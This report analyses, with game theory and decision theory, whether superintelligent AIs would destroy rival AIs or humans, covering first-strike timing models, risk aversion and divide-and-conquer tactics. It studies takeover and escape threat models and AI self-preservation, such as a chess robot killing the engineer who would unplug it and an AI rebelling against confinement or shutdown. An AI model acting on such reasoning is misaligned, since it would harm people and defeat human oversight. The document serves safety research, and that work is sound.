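# Would Superintelligences Destroy Their Rivals, and Would They Learn from Past Mistakes?

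## What the question asks, and the ideas needed to answer it

A superintelligence is an agent that greatly outperforms the best humans in nearly every domain, including strategy. Nobody has built one yet, but researchers in AI, philosophy and game theory have asked how one would treat others that could compete with it, and in particular whether it would destroy them.

Suppose one superintelligence has the goal of calculating as many decimals of pi as it can, and another of making as many paperclips as it can. Both can use the same matter and energy, and atoms made into paperclips can't also be used in computers, so their goals conflict even though neither hates the other. When they discover each other, each can attack, offer a deal, or wait and learn more. Waiting risks letting the other grow stronger or attack first.

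In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) used goals as odd as these to argue that an artificial mind need not care about anything a person or an animal cares about. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, has a much more ordinary setting, in which the leading AI company, OpenBrain, is only one month ahead of two strong competitors.

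Because the definition includes strategy, a superintelligence would know about its competitors and plan around them. A chess program, by contrast, beats every human at chess without any awareness that other chess programs exist. A superintelligence would not always win, though. The common picture of one outwitting humans is a poor guide to what happens when the opponent is just as clever.

In this report, a rival is any agent that could stop another from getting what it wants or force it to share resources. A rival need not be hostile or equally powerful. Two superintelligences too far apart ever to affect each other are not rivals, however much their goals conflict. Bostrom uses "singleton" for an agent that has no significant rivals and can settle everything alone. *The Polarity Problem*, by Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, calls an outcome unipolar if a single superintelligence shapes the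 future and multipolar if several do. Much of the question is whether a multipolar world would stay multipolar.

### Ways to remove a competitor

Destroying a rival is only one way to end competition with it. Thomas Schelling wrote in *The Diplomacy of Violence* (1966) that a country with enough force can expel, occupy, seize, disarm, confine and deny access, as well as exterminate, all without bargaining. A superintelligence would have similar options. The pi agent could outcompete the paperclip agent by getting to unclaimed matter first; Bostrom notes that a late starter may find nothing left to colonise. It could contain its rival, say within one star system, or disarm it by taking its weapons and leaving its factories. It could also absorb the rival through a merger, creating a single agent that calculates some digits of pi and makes some paperclips.

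Eliminating a rival means permanently ending its ability to act, and only destroying it does that. An outcompeted rival can still act with whatever it has. A contained rival may break out, and a disarmed one may rearm. After a merger, the successor continues to pursue the absorbed agent's goal.

Software makes the line harder to draw. Bostrom points out that a software agent could switch bodies or copy itself exactly, so its survival might depend more on keeping its goals than on keeping any particular machine. By that standard, destroying a data centre full of copies of a paperclip agent would not eliminate it if one copy survived elsewhere, but changing every copy's goal to calculating pi would, even if the hardware was undamaged.

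Many authors write about "disempowerment", which is broader than destruction. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026), for example, models a conflict between humans and AI systems in which an "attack" by humans covers shutdown, retraining and total control. Showing that a superintelligence would disempower its rivals therefore isn't enough to show that it would destroy them. We would also need a reason why it wouldn't leave them powerless but still in existence.

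### What a superintelligence would want

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it serves another goal. The pi agent's final goal is to produce digits, and it wants electricity only because electricity helps it do that. People usually value their own survival for its own sake, but Bostrom observes that an artificial agent could place no such value on survival and still try to stay in existence, because it could then do more to achieve its goal.

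The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, and he leaves open whether an agent with a bizarre goal would count as fully rational in some richer sense. The thesis is only about what is possible, so we can't infer from it which goals real superintelligences are likely to have, or that engineers could easily give one a goal of their choosing. Some philosophers reject the thesis, and their objection matters most to the question of whether moral knowledge would change what a superintelligence wants.

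Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would share many instrumental goals. Bostrom lists self-preservation, protecting one's final goals from change, better thinking, better technology and more resources. How much behaviour the thesis predicts is disputed. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims: that something would help an agent achieve its goal, that the agent will pursue it, and that the agent will pursue it to a catastrophic degree. For example, money would help with most of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank to get it. Bostrom also cautions that the possible presence of other superintelligences complicates an agent's reasons for pursuing these instrumental goals in ways nobody fully understands. Whether removing competitors is also a shared goal needs a separate argument.

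### Expected utility and the prisoner's dilemma

Knowing what an agent wants isn't enough to predict what it will do when outcomes are uncertain. The usual tool for that is expected utility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains as a weighted average. For each act, the agent scores how good each possible outcome would be, multiplies each score by the outcome's probability, and adds up the results. It then picks the act with the highest total.

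As an invented example, suppose the pi agent's utility is the percentage of the available matter it ends up controlling. A deal would split the matter evenly, for a utility of 50. A war would destroy a fifth of the matter and leave the rest to the winner, so winning has a utility of 80 and losing has a utility of 0. If the agent has a 60% chance of winning, attacking has an expected utility of 0.6 × 80 = 48, so the deal is better even though the agent would probably win a war. Attacking is better when the chance of winning is above 62.5%. At 70%, for example, its expected utility is 56.

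People often fail to maximize expected utility, but that is weak evidence about an agent that plans far better than they do. Problems in the theory itself are more troubling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), describes the theory as the prevailing account of instrumental rationality but lists unbounded value and imprecise probabilities among the main challenges to it. Both could easily arise here, because the goal "as many paperclips as possible" sets no obvious limit on value, and an agent that has just met an unfamiliar rival may have no precise probability of beating it.

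The calculation above also ignores the fact that the rival is making choices too. Game theory deals with situations where each side's best choice can depend on what the other does. Salib and Goldstein use the following payoffs for their game between humans and AI systems. Here A and B stand for any two rivals, and A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B attacks | B leaves A alone |
|---|---|---|
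| **A attacks** | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| **A leaves B alone** | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

If B attacks, A gets 1000 by attacking and 0 by holding back. If B holds back, A gets 5000 by attacking and 3000 by holding back. Attacking is better for A either way, and the same reasoning applies to B. So both attack and get 1000 each, although each would get 3000 if both held back.

This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by turning on the other, whatever the other does, but both are worse off if both do so than if neither does. Mutual attack is the game's only Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no player can gain by changing only its own move. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) notes that players with any goals at all, not just selfish ones, can face this dilemma, so an agent that cares only about pi can face it too.

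Only the ranking of the numbers matters, and it comes from four assumptions. Salib and Goldstein assume that a successful attacker gains the resources its victim would have used, that attacks destroy some of what there is to win, that attacking is better than having to defend, and that a two-sided war destroys more than a one-sided attack. They also assume that each side attacks to disempower the other permanently, since a rival that survives may regroup and strike back.

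The order of the payoffs determines which game the two sides are playing. If the payoff for a surprise attack falls from 5000 to 2500, peace becomes an equilibrium, because a side that expects peace now prefers 3000 to 2500. Mutual attack remains an equilibrium too, so each side's choice depends on what it expects of the other. Game theorists call this an assurance game. If, in the original table, mutual war is instead made worse than being attacked without fighting back, say −1000 each, the game becomes chicken, and a side that is sure of an attack does best to give way. Salib and Goldstein accept that either game could fit. They chose the prisoner's dilemma because it applies widely and is the hardest of these games to escape, so their table doesn't show that real superintelligences would face one.

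Whether the game is repeated also matters. In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play a prisoner's dilemma a hundred times, and the players didn't betray each other every time. The mathematician John Nash replied that this didn't show what would be rational in a single round. An attempt to eliminate a rival looks more like a single round, because if it succeeds, nobody is left to retaliate in the next one.

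### What a decision to destroy depends on

A superintelligence that decides to destroy a rival needs a motive, the ability to do it, no better alternative, and certain beliefs about the rival. Arguments on this subject often establish one of these and assume the rest.

In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a similar complaint about arguments that AI systems would seize power from humans. Carlsmith argues that it isn't enough to show that power would be useful to an AI. One has to compare its best plan for seizing power with its best other option, considering how much it wants power, how likely the plan is to succeed, how bad failure would be, and whether it objects to anything the plan requires. The same comparison applies to destroying a rival.

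A superintelligence can have a motive to destroy its rivals without hating them. Competition for matter is enough, and so is fear. But some goals give an agent very little reason to attack. For example, an agent that cares only about finishing a piece of code in the next ten minutes would gain nothing from a war that takes a year.

A superintelligence's ability to destroy a rival depends on the rival and on timing. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that the first powerful AI to appear would have reason to attack later ones, and that its success would depend on whether it was ready before they had a defence. Eliminating a rival is also harder than defeating it, since the attacker has to destroy every copy.

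The alternatives include every other way of removing a competitor, as well as trading with it or leaving it alone. In the pi agent example, a 60% chance of victory did not justify war because the deal on offer was good. If there were no deal, or if the other side could break it the next day, the same odds would favour war.

An agent acts on its beliefs about the other side's strength and intentions, but how much those beliefs matter depends on the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, A needs to know only its own payoffs, because attacking is better whatever B does. In the assurance game, A's best choice depends on what it expects B to do, so two agents that would both prefer peace can end up at war because each has misjudged the other. Great intelligence may not prevent this if the other side is equally good at hiding its strength and intentions.

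Most of this accounting is unnecessary if one AI has overwhelming power. Carlsmith points out that an AI able to take over the world very easily, by many different routes, would have little to fear from failure and could avoid any route it objected to. Even a slight preference for being in charge might then be enough to motivate a takeover. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses formal decision theory and reaches a compatible conclusion, that the idea of power as a shared instrumental goal contains some truth but may predict little in general, and predicts more for agents within reach of absolute power. When AIs are nearly equal in power, each of the four conditions needs its own argument.

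### Three kinds of rival

The conditions also look different depending on who the rival is.

In the scenario with OpenBrain and its competitors, the rival is another AI. The two AIs may be close in ability, live on the same planet and depend on the same chips and power stations. They can communicate almost instantly. Either may also be improving fast, so a one-month lead could matter a great deal, or disappear before anyone acts on it.

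An agent might know almost nothing about a rival civilisation that is far away. A signal that has travelled for a thousand years shows what its senders were like a thousand years ago, and a reply takes another thousand years. Each side finds it hard to judge the other's abilities and motives, and they may have no practical way to negotiate before one of them has to decide what to do.

Humans might be weak opponents for a true superintelligence, but they could build a second superintelligence that would be a strong one. Bostrom remarks that humans might threaten such an agent and are certainly physical resources. Salib and Goldstein describe a more immediate conflict, in which a company that owns an AI with unwanted goals has every incentive to switch it off and replace it with a better-behaved one. Still, the AI might be able to protect itself from a competitor without killing anyone, by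 keeping people away from advanced chips, which in Schelling's terms is denying access. Anyone who argues that the AI would exterminate humans therefore has to explain why this milder measure would fail, or why the AI would want the resources that people use.

### Where learning from the past comes in

A superintelligence could presumably read the whole record of humans' disastrous dealings with rivals, and what it learned could change its beliefs, its strategy or its goals. Salib and Goldstein mention the First World War as arguably a preventive war, one that a power starts because it expects its opponent to be stronger later. Suppose the pi agent studies how that war began in 1914. It might come to believe that rivals who expect to fall behind are more dangerous than they look. It might change its strategy and open talks earlier than it had planned. Or it might come to think that mass killing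 is wrong, and want to avoid it even when killing would lead to more digits of pi.

The changes in belief and strategy come from strategic lessons, which are lessons from a past failure about which actions work. The change in goals would require a moral lesson about what is worth wanting or what is wrong to do. Strategic lessons don't always favour peace. Another agent might conclude from the same history that the mistake was to attack too late or with too little force.

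Bostrom's account of goals suggests that a superintelligence would learn strategic lessons more easily than lessons that require changing its final goals. An intelligent agent routinely changes its instrumental goals as it learns, but it has a reason to protect its final goals, because a future self with different final goals would stop working for the present ones. Bostrom does allow exceptions, so a strategic lesson could sometimes change a final goal. For example, an agent that keeps losing good deals because nobody trusts it might make keeping its promises a final goal and let others verify the change.

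## Removing competitors as a means to other ends

Bostrom's list of shared instrumental goals includes survival and resources, but removing competitors isn't a separate item on it. Several authors argue that an agent with those goals would want to remove its competitors anyway, because they use up resources and can be dangerous. The argument goes like this:

1. The agent's goals can absorb more and more resources without limit.
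2. Its rivals take those resources, or threaten to.
3. The agent can remove its rivals at an acceptable cost.
4. Nothing in its goals forbids removing them.
5. Therefore, it removes them.

The argument does not require anyone to give the agent an aggressive goal, so it applies even to machines whose builders intended something harmless. But each premise is false of some agents, and "removes" could mean containing or disarming a rival as well as destroying it.

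### From a chess robot to a coalition of superintelligences

In *The basic AI drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain drives, meaning tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them. His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of a 2008 conference talk on the paper, gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. More space, time, energy and matter would help it play, and it has no built-in concern about hurting others to get them.

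In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro extended the chess robot example to killing. The robot can't win games if it is unplugged, so it will try to stop anyone from unplugging it. If it expects a particular engineer to keep trying, it acquires the subgoal of stopping that engineer permanently, and its chess goal gives it no reason to avoid murder. Omohundro lists trade, manipulation, theft, domination and murder as ways to get resources that others hold. The robot would choose whichever method worked best, which could be trade.

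Bostrom's 2012 paper discusses removing threats only in its conclusion, where it argues that an agent that wants to calculate pi would, in many situations, have a reason to acquire unlimited resources and to eliminate potential threats if it can. The agent might cooperate with humans for years, then destroy them as soon as it expected that doing so would get it more digits. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom went further, arguing that existential catastrophe is the default outcome of creating a machine superintelligence. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow later used decision theory to test the reasoning behind that claim.

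Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply the argument to competitors in *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence would prefer to share the long-run future with as few other superintelligences as possible, ideally none, because an undivided universe leaves more for any preference that it can never fully satisfy. Even hopelessly weak humans matter, since they could build a second superintelligence that might destroy the first or force it to share the universe. The first one doesn't control when that happens, and Yudkowsky and Soares think the deadline could push a young AI to act before it is ready.

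Some people hope that several superintelligences could restrain one another. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a coalition would have the same attitude to newcomers as a single agent would, because its members wouldn't want to divide their resources again. Suppose four members each hold a quarter of all resources. Adding a fifth equal member would cut each share to 20%, so all four have a reason to keep anyone from building one. They have a weaker reason to fight a fifth superintelligence that already exists. Even if they were certain to win, a war that used up more than a fifth of the resources would leave them worse off than letting it in. They might still fight if they expected many more newcomers.

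### Wanting more and gambling for more

An agent can always want more resources and still refuse to fight for them. Suppose it can either keep half of all resources for certain or fight, with a 60% chance of getting everything and a 40% chance of getting nothing. If everything has a utility of 1 and nothing has a utility of 0, the agent will refuse to fight when half has a utility above 0.6.

| How the agent values a share of all resources | A certain half | 60% chance of everything | Choice |
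|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: utility equals the share | 0.5 | 0.6 | Gamble |
| Square root: utility is the square root of the share | about 0.71 | 0.6 | Take the half |
| Mixed: 0.5 for having any share at all, plus half the share | 0.75 | 0.6 | Take the half |
| Capped: 1% of all resources satisfies it completely | 1 | 0.6 | Take the half |

The square-root agent is what economists call risk-averse. It always wants more, but the first half of the universe is worth 0.71 to it and the second half only 0.29, so it won't risk the first half for a 60% chance of winning the second. It would gamble only if its chance of winning were above 71%, and it would take any certain share above 36% over the 60% gamble.

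Carl Shulman, who studies risks from AI, argues that a wide variety of goals would make an agent risk-averse about resources, and his *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique* allows only a narrow class of exceptions. In *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a talk on her joint work with Shulman, Anna Salamon gives the example of an AI that wants copies of a particular genome, up to some maximum number. If a trillionth of the universe has room for that many copies, the AI prefers a guaranteed trillionth to a 10% chance of the whole. If it needs the whole universe to reach the maximum, the 10% chance is worth 100 billion times as much to it as the guaranteed trillionth.

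The result is less obvious if the maximum is far beyond what the universe could hold. Then almost everything the AI could hope to gain may depend on some unlikely discovery in physics, such as a wormhole leading to vastly more matter. Owning twice as much of the universe wouldn't double its chance of making that discovery, so Salamon suggests that even this AI may be fairly risk-averse. This argument depends on a guess about how physics research scales, but it shows that an agent that wants enormous amounts of resources needn't be inclined to take big risks.

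Bostrom argues that even an agent with modest goals could keep acquiring resources. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could use more resources to count them again and again, becoming very slightly more confident each time. An agent that cares only about one small region of space could use the rest of the universe to defend it. But Bostrom assumes that the agent can get the extra resources with little or no sacrifice or risk, which is plausible for an empty star system and much less so for one that a rival defends. If the agent is already 99.9999% sure of its 32 paperclips, more resources can add at most one chance in a million, far too little to justify a war with a 1% chance of losing the paperclips. The agent might still attack for safety, rather than for resources, if it thought the rival was more than 1% likely to destroy its paperclips someday.

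Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to care about many strange things, perhaps millions. If even one of these preferences has no limit, the agent can always use more resources. The mixed agent in the table also has an unlimited preference, but it still takes the certain half, because losing a war would also prevent it from satisfying the goal that needs few resources.

Some goals would make an AI willing to take the gamble. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by the research group Forethought, describes an AI that values every extra paperclip equally and can turn resources into paperclips at a constant rate. It therefore values every extra unit of resources equally too. If it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe, only an offer of more than half the universe would persuade it not to try. Nobody knows how many superintelligences would have goals like this. Forethought proposes training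 AIs to be risk-averse, which would be unnecessary if we could count on every AI turning out that way.

### Whether a rival is only an obstacle

A rival may be useful as well as dangerous, and some agents that look like rivals aren't.

Tarsney points out that one agent can have power without reducing another's. If some friends ordering a pizza all want mushrooms and green peppers, but would all go along with anything else one of them suggested, then each has complete power over the pizza. Tarsney thinks power becomes at least partly a contest when agents want different things and won't defer to each other. Two superintelligences with different goals would probably be in that position, but two with the same goal might not be. Omohundro notes that several copies of a system might achieve more together than one could alone, although each would still trust its own commitment to the goal more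 than the others'.

As Thorstad recounts, Alexander Turner and colleagues used a simplified mathematical model in 2021 to argue that most goals favour keeping one's options open. They conjectured that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of everyone else. Thorstad replies that a reason to keep options open isn't by itself a reason to disempower anyone, and cites Gallow's point that getting rid of humans could close off options, because fewer agents would be left to interact with. Destroying a rival is also irreversible. An agent that spares a rival can usually attack it later, unless the rival grows too strong in the meantime.

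Gallow finds that even agents with randomly chosen desires would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance. It is unclear whether this bias would favour attacking a rival, because a war leaves a great deal to chance and so does living next to a rival that might start one. Yudkowsky and Soares use a similar idea to argue for removing others, since a superintelligence would prefer plans in which other agents make few or no important decisions. They could add that a machine sharing the superintelligence's goals could soon do anything useful that a human does, and do it better. This argument is good when applied to humans but weaker when applied to an equal, which may know things the superintelligence would take a long time to discover for itself.

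### What removing a rival costs

The argument is easiest to make about an agent that can't lose. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, considers AIs that might defeat humanity but can't be confident of it. The poorer odds make such an AI less inclined to attack. As in Carlsmith's account, its choice depends mostly on whether attacking or cooperating has the higher expected utility.

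In Salamon's version, humans have confined an AI that puts its chance of escaping and taking over the universe at 80%. They will shut it down if it tries and fails, and give it a reward, shown on Salamon's slide as a lollipop, if it cooperates. Cooperation is better for the AI if the reward is worth more than 80% of what the universe is worth to it. The square-root agent would still need more than 64% of the universe, so mild risk aversion isn't enough. For a small reward to work, the AI's utility has to level off much earlier.

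Forethought works through such a case, in which the AI's utility is 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is its wealth in dollars. This is 0 when the AI has nothing, about 0.63 at $100, and very close to 1 at $1,000. Suppose the AI has a 50% chance of winning everything by rebelling, and thinks humans are only 51% likely to pay it as promised. Rebelling has an expected utility of almost exactly 0.5. A promise of $394 has an expected utility of 0.51 × (1 − e^(−3.94)), which is just over 0.5, so the AI cooperates.

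A deal like this benefits both sides, even though one is much weaker, because the humans keep nearly everything and the AI avoids a gamble it dislikes. Shulman suggests building AIs whose demands take few resources to satisfy, and making credible commitments that narrow the gap between what they would get from cooperating and what they would get from winning. Without an offer, an AI has much less reason to cooperate. Forethought notes that people would probably modify or shut down an AI that openly pursued an unwanted goal, so even a risk-averse one may have little to lose by rebelling.

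Proponents of the argument can accept all this but say it doesn't apply to superintelligences. Salamon grants that trade works only in a middle range of AI capability. A very weak AI is no danger, and a very strong one is more likely to win than humans are to keep their promise. The AI that Forethought describes, for example, would reject any payment it was 51% sure of receiving if it had a 52% chance of winning. A superintelligence facing only humans might well be too strong for any offer to help.

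A superintelligence that fought another of similar strength might have a close to even chance of winning, and the war could destroy much of what it wanted. So removing a rival tends to be least risky and destructive when the rival is weak, which is also when the rival takes the fewest resources and poses the least threat. The rivals most worth removing early are weak now but could soon be strong, such as humans with enough chips to build another superintelligence, or an AI that is one month behind. Whether the superintelligence should strike them depends on how long its lead will last.

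### Values that weigh against killing

Omohundro's chess robot is willing to kill because its goal includes nothing about people. He thought designers should give such systems cooperative goals and support those goals with laws and enforcement.

Thorstad doubts that advanced AIs would have such bare goals. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that gives everyone alive tumours because that is the fastest way to find a cure for cancer. Thorstad told GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider this plan. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Proponents can answer that the model's reply shows that it understands the reasons against the plan, but not how much weight it would give them in a real decision with far more at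 stake.

The weight an agent gives to human life matters because a fixed penalty for killing may be too small. Suppose the pi agent counts each human death as being as bad as losing a trillion digits. Killing all eight billion people would then be as bad as losing 8 × 10²¹ digits. If human extinction allowed it to calculate 10³⁰ more digits, it would still kill everyone. Thorstad calls a similar problem "rapid swamping", in which an agent values some achievable goal so much that it outweighs the harm of disempowering humanity. However, he sees no good argument that developers will build agents this badly misaligned.

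It also matters exactly what the agent objects to. In the 2008 talk, Omohundro discussed designing a system to feel revulsion at changing its own code. He predicted that it would treat the revulsion as a problem to solve, perhaps by building another system to do the work. An agent that objected only to killing people itself might likewise build another system to kill them, but it would have no reason to do so if it wanted people to stay alive.

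Tarsney assumes we know nothing about an agent's basic preferences. The agent might dislike seeking power for its own sake, but it is about as likely to enjoy it, so allowing for such preferences may not weaken the general tendency to seek power. Thorstad objects to judging an agent by all the goals it might have had. If someone would rather help an old woman across the street than rob her, that preference isn't a matter of luck, even though there are many crimes they could have preferred. Thorstad's objection is stronger for an AI that people have trained extensively on human values, while Tarsney's assumption of ignorance is closer to the truth for a civilisation nobody has met.

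Values that protect people may not protect a rival AI, though. An AI could refuse to harm any human and still see no objection to deleting every copy of a paperclip agent. It might even think it had a duty to delete them if the agent endangered people.

### From removing a rival to destroying it

Even if all four premises are true of an agent, they show only that it has a reason to stop its rivals from taking or threatening its resources. Yudkowsky and Soares describe two ways the agent could be rid of future competitors. It could permanently take away humanity's ability to build them, or become so strong that no later superintelligence could even slightly inconvenience it. They add that becoming that strong may be impossible if defending against some attacks always takes a lot of resources. Neither way, as described, requires killing everyone. To conclude that the agent would destroy its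 rivals, we must also assume that destroying them would serve its goals better than any milder measure.

Suppose the pi agent controls a galaxy of 100 billion stars, except for one star where it has confined the paperclip agent. Destroying the paperclip agent would gain it that star, but there is a one-in-a-million chance that the attack goes wrong and it loses everything. Even for an agent with linear utility, that risk is 100,000 times as bad as doing without the star. It should attack only if the paperclip agent has more than about a one-in-a-million chance of breaking out and doing similar damage. The decision depends almost entirely on whether attacking or standing guard is riskier, which we can't infer from the pi agent's appetite for resources.

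Humans are in a different position because they live where the first superintelligence would probably start out. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the danger to people comes from indifference, so the AI could kill them because it had other uses for the Earth, even if it had already made sure they could never build a competitor. Sparing them might take a large share of the AI's resources while it had only the Earth to work with, but would take a very small share once it could use the rest of the solar system, since the Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. An AI that cared only about pi would take even that small share if it gave up nothing by doing so. But if human survival was worth even a millionth as much to it as everything else it wanted, it would have a good reason to leave people enough to live on, as long as it needed few resources to keep them from building a rival.

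## When striking first would pay

An agent that would be better off without a rival can still wait if the rival will be just as easy to remove next year. It has a stronger reason to strike early if the rival is about to build a defence or may be about to attack. An agent may attack a rival it doesn't fear because it would lose the chance by waiting, or attack out of fear even though it would have preferred peace.

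### How long a head start lasts

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein study opportunity with the lag-attack-defence model. Two AIs, a leader and then a laggard, each go through a "takeoff", which ends when the AI is freely pursuing its own goals and can plan an attack or a defence. The lag is the time between the starts of the two takeoffs. After takeoff, the leader needs time to carry out an attack that would permanently disempower the laggard, and the laggard needs time to set up a defence that would stop it.

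The leader ends up alone if its attack time is shorter than the lag plus the laggard's defence time. The length of takeoff doesn't affect the outcome, because it delays both AIs equally. Suppose takeoff lasts 100 days, the lag is 15 days, an attack takes 30 days and a defence takes 3. The leader can attack on day 130. The laggard starts on day 15, finishes its takeoff on day 115 and has its defence ready on day 118, so it survives with 12 days to spare. If takeoff lasted only 10 days, the leader could attack on day 40 and the laggard would be safe on day 28, which is still 12 days earlier.

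This rule favours the attacker. If attacking and defending take equally long, any lag at all is enough for the leader to win.

Nobody knows what the three times would be, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also treat them as normally distributed and calculate the chance that the leader wins. Two of their cases show how much the answer can vary:

| Mean lag | Mean attack time | Mean defence time | Chance that the leader ends up alone |
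|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6 | 3 | nearly 1 |
| 15 | 30 | 3 | about 0.003 |

When the lag is 60, the leader can strike long before the laggard finishes its takeoff. When it is 15, the average attack comes 12 units of time too late. The leader's chance is then only 0.003, partly because the uncertainties are small, with a standard deviation of 3 for the lag and the attack time and 1 for the defence time. If the lag and the attack time each had a standard deviation of 12, the leader's chance would be about 24%. Someone less certain about the timing should therefore be much less confident that both AIs would survive, even if they think an attack would probably be too slow.

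Drawing on cybersecurity research, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively expect attacks to be quicker than defences. Suppose a rival's software has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find one at random. There is a 99% chance that the attacker's flaw is one the defender missed. If each finds 99, the attacker still has a 99% chance of knowing the one flaw the defender missed. The attacker loses this advantage only when the defender finds all 100. Real searches overlap more than this, because both sides tend to find the easy flaws first. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, whom Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein cite, argue that the balance may shift towards defence as both sides invest more. Two superintelligences would presumably invest heavily, so the experience of human hackers may be a poor guide to whether attack or defence would have the advantage.

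The result about takeoff time also depends on both AIs taking off equally fast. A laggard that copied the leader's methods and took off 20 days faster would gain as much as if it had started 20 days earlier.

Bostrom's 2014 book suggests that the shape of the takeoff also matters. Suppose going from human level to strong superintelligence takes nine months of slow progress, then three months of fast progress, and the leader is six months ahead. The leader will be strongly superintelligent three months before its rival reaches the fast stage. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reply that this makes no difference in their model, because an attack's success depends only on timing, not on how strong the two sides are. But a much stronger attacker would presumably need less time to attack, so the shape of the takeoff could still matter.

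### Being able to win and choosing to attack

A leader that could win might still choose not to attack. Suppose victory is worth 100 to it and leaving the laggard alone is worth 60. If a failed attack is worth 50, attacking is the better choice when the chance of success is above 20%. If a failed attack would provoke retaliation that leaves the leader with nothing, the chance of success must be above 60%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect leaders to attack in almost every case unless failure carries a substantial penalty, such as retaliation or a refusal to trade.

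That prediction weakens if an AI doesn't know whether it is the leader. Suppose it thinks that it is equally likely to be 180 days ahead of its rival or 180 days behind. An attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defence takes 10. If it attacks while ahead, it will win easily. If it is behind, it can't win, because its rival can finish a defence before the attack is ready. Its chance of winning is therefore at most 50%, and if it is behind, it will have prepared an attack when it urgently needed a defence. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that AIs in this position would be more inclined to defend themselves, and that keeping AIs unsure of their place in the race could help to prevent attacks.

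Extra rivals have a similar effect. An AI with a 90% chance of defeating any one rival has only a 35% chance of defeating all ten, if the ten outcomes are independent. They might not be, because ten AIs running on the same software could all be defeated through the same flaw.

### Hidden copies and small leads

The lag-attack-defence model assumes that a successful attack is final, but the attacker might miss a copy of its rival. If it has a 90% chance of finding each copy, it has a 35% chance of finding all of ten and a 0.5% chance of finding all of fifty. Making copies could therefore be a very quick defence. But the rival must make them before the attack, and a leader with a long enough lead could strike while the rival was still in training on its developers' computers. A hidden copy could let the rival return, but it does nothing until someone runs it, so an attacker that controlled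 all the advanced chips could miss a few copies without being in much danger.

Leads between AIs could also stay small. Training a new model can take months, so even an AI that designs better successors has to wait for each one, and a close competitor can train its own in the meantime. Building chip factories and power stations takes even longer. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, the leader will slow down first and the others will catch up. Slow routes to power, such as winning elections or buying up the world's chips, would then take longer than the lead lasts, so the main danger would be sabotage, probably through computer networks.

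Whether striking first makes sense depends a lot on how fast the AIs are improving. If their strength doubles every year, a three-month lead makes the leader 19% stronger than its rival. If it doubles every week, the same lead makes the leader about 8,000 times stronger. An AI that could improve itself without months of retraining might be much closer to the second case.

In the student dissertation *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) points out that a laggard can stop the leader without matching it, and that developing the means to do so usually takes less time than achieving domination. The United States had the atomic bomb first and still didn't gain control of the world. Wu adds that a leader may not know about competitors working in secret, so it can't count on having disabled them all.

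### Removing rivals one at a time

A leader stronger than any single rival may still be weaker than all of them together. If it has 40% of the total strength and three rivals have 20% each, it can beat any one of them but not all three together. An attack also shows the others what the leader is willing to do. In a note, *Why Hobbes' State of Nature Is Best Modeled by an Assurance Game* argues that among people living without a government, anyone who attacks first risks violence from those they attack and marks themselves as someone the others should eliminate first.

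The leader would therefore like to attack its rivals one at a time, without the others joining in. Che, Huang and Lim (2026), in *First They Came for the Others*, use game theory to show when this can work. In their model, an attacker knows how much it would gain from conquering each of two victims, but the victims don't. Together the victims could resist well, but one that fights alone does worse than one that surrenders. When the attacker moves against one of them, the other has to guess whether it is next. If it thinks this is unlikely enough, it stays out and the isolated victim surrenders. The attacker can then turn on the bystander. If both victims knew they were targets, they would fight together, so in this model the attacker can divide them only because the bystander is unsure of the attacker's aims.

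Raising the cost of an attack can make attacks more likely. In one example from Che and colleagues, the attacker's gain from each victim lies between 0 and 1, and the bystander joins the fight only if it thinks it is at least 60% likely to be next. When an attack costs between 0.2 and 0.25, nobody attacks, because the victims would unite. Just above 0.25, the bystander can infer from an attack at that cost that the attacker had a special reason to want that particular victim. It therefore stays out, and the chance of an attack jumps from zero to about 94%. Raising the cost further then reduces that chance.

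Che and colleagues had human politics in mind, such as the "salami tactics" of Mátyás Rákosi, the communist leader of Hungary, who used the term for removing the opposition slice by slice. Each remaining group could hope that it wasn't next. Superintelligences might be harder to divide. Che and colleagues find that the tactic is harder to sustain when the victims think their fates are linked, and AIs that understood instrumental convergence would have good reason to think so, because an attacker that wanted one rival's chips would probably want everyone else's too. The attacker could still claim a special reason, for example that its victim had been planning an attack.

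The model also fits conquest better than elimination. In the model, isolated victims surrender because fighting alone would leave them worse off, but an AI that expects to lose everything anyway has much less reason to surrender. It might fight alone, and the attacker would then have to win a war against each rival in turn.

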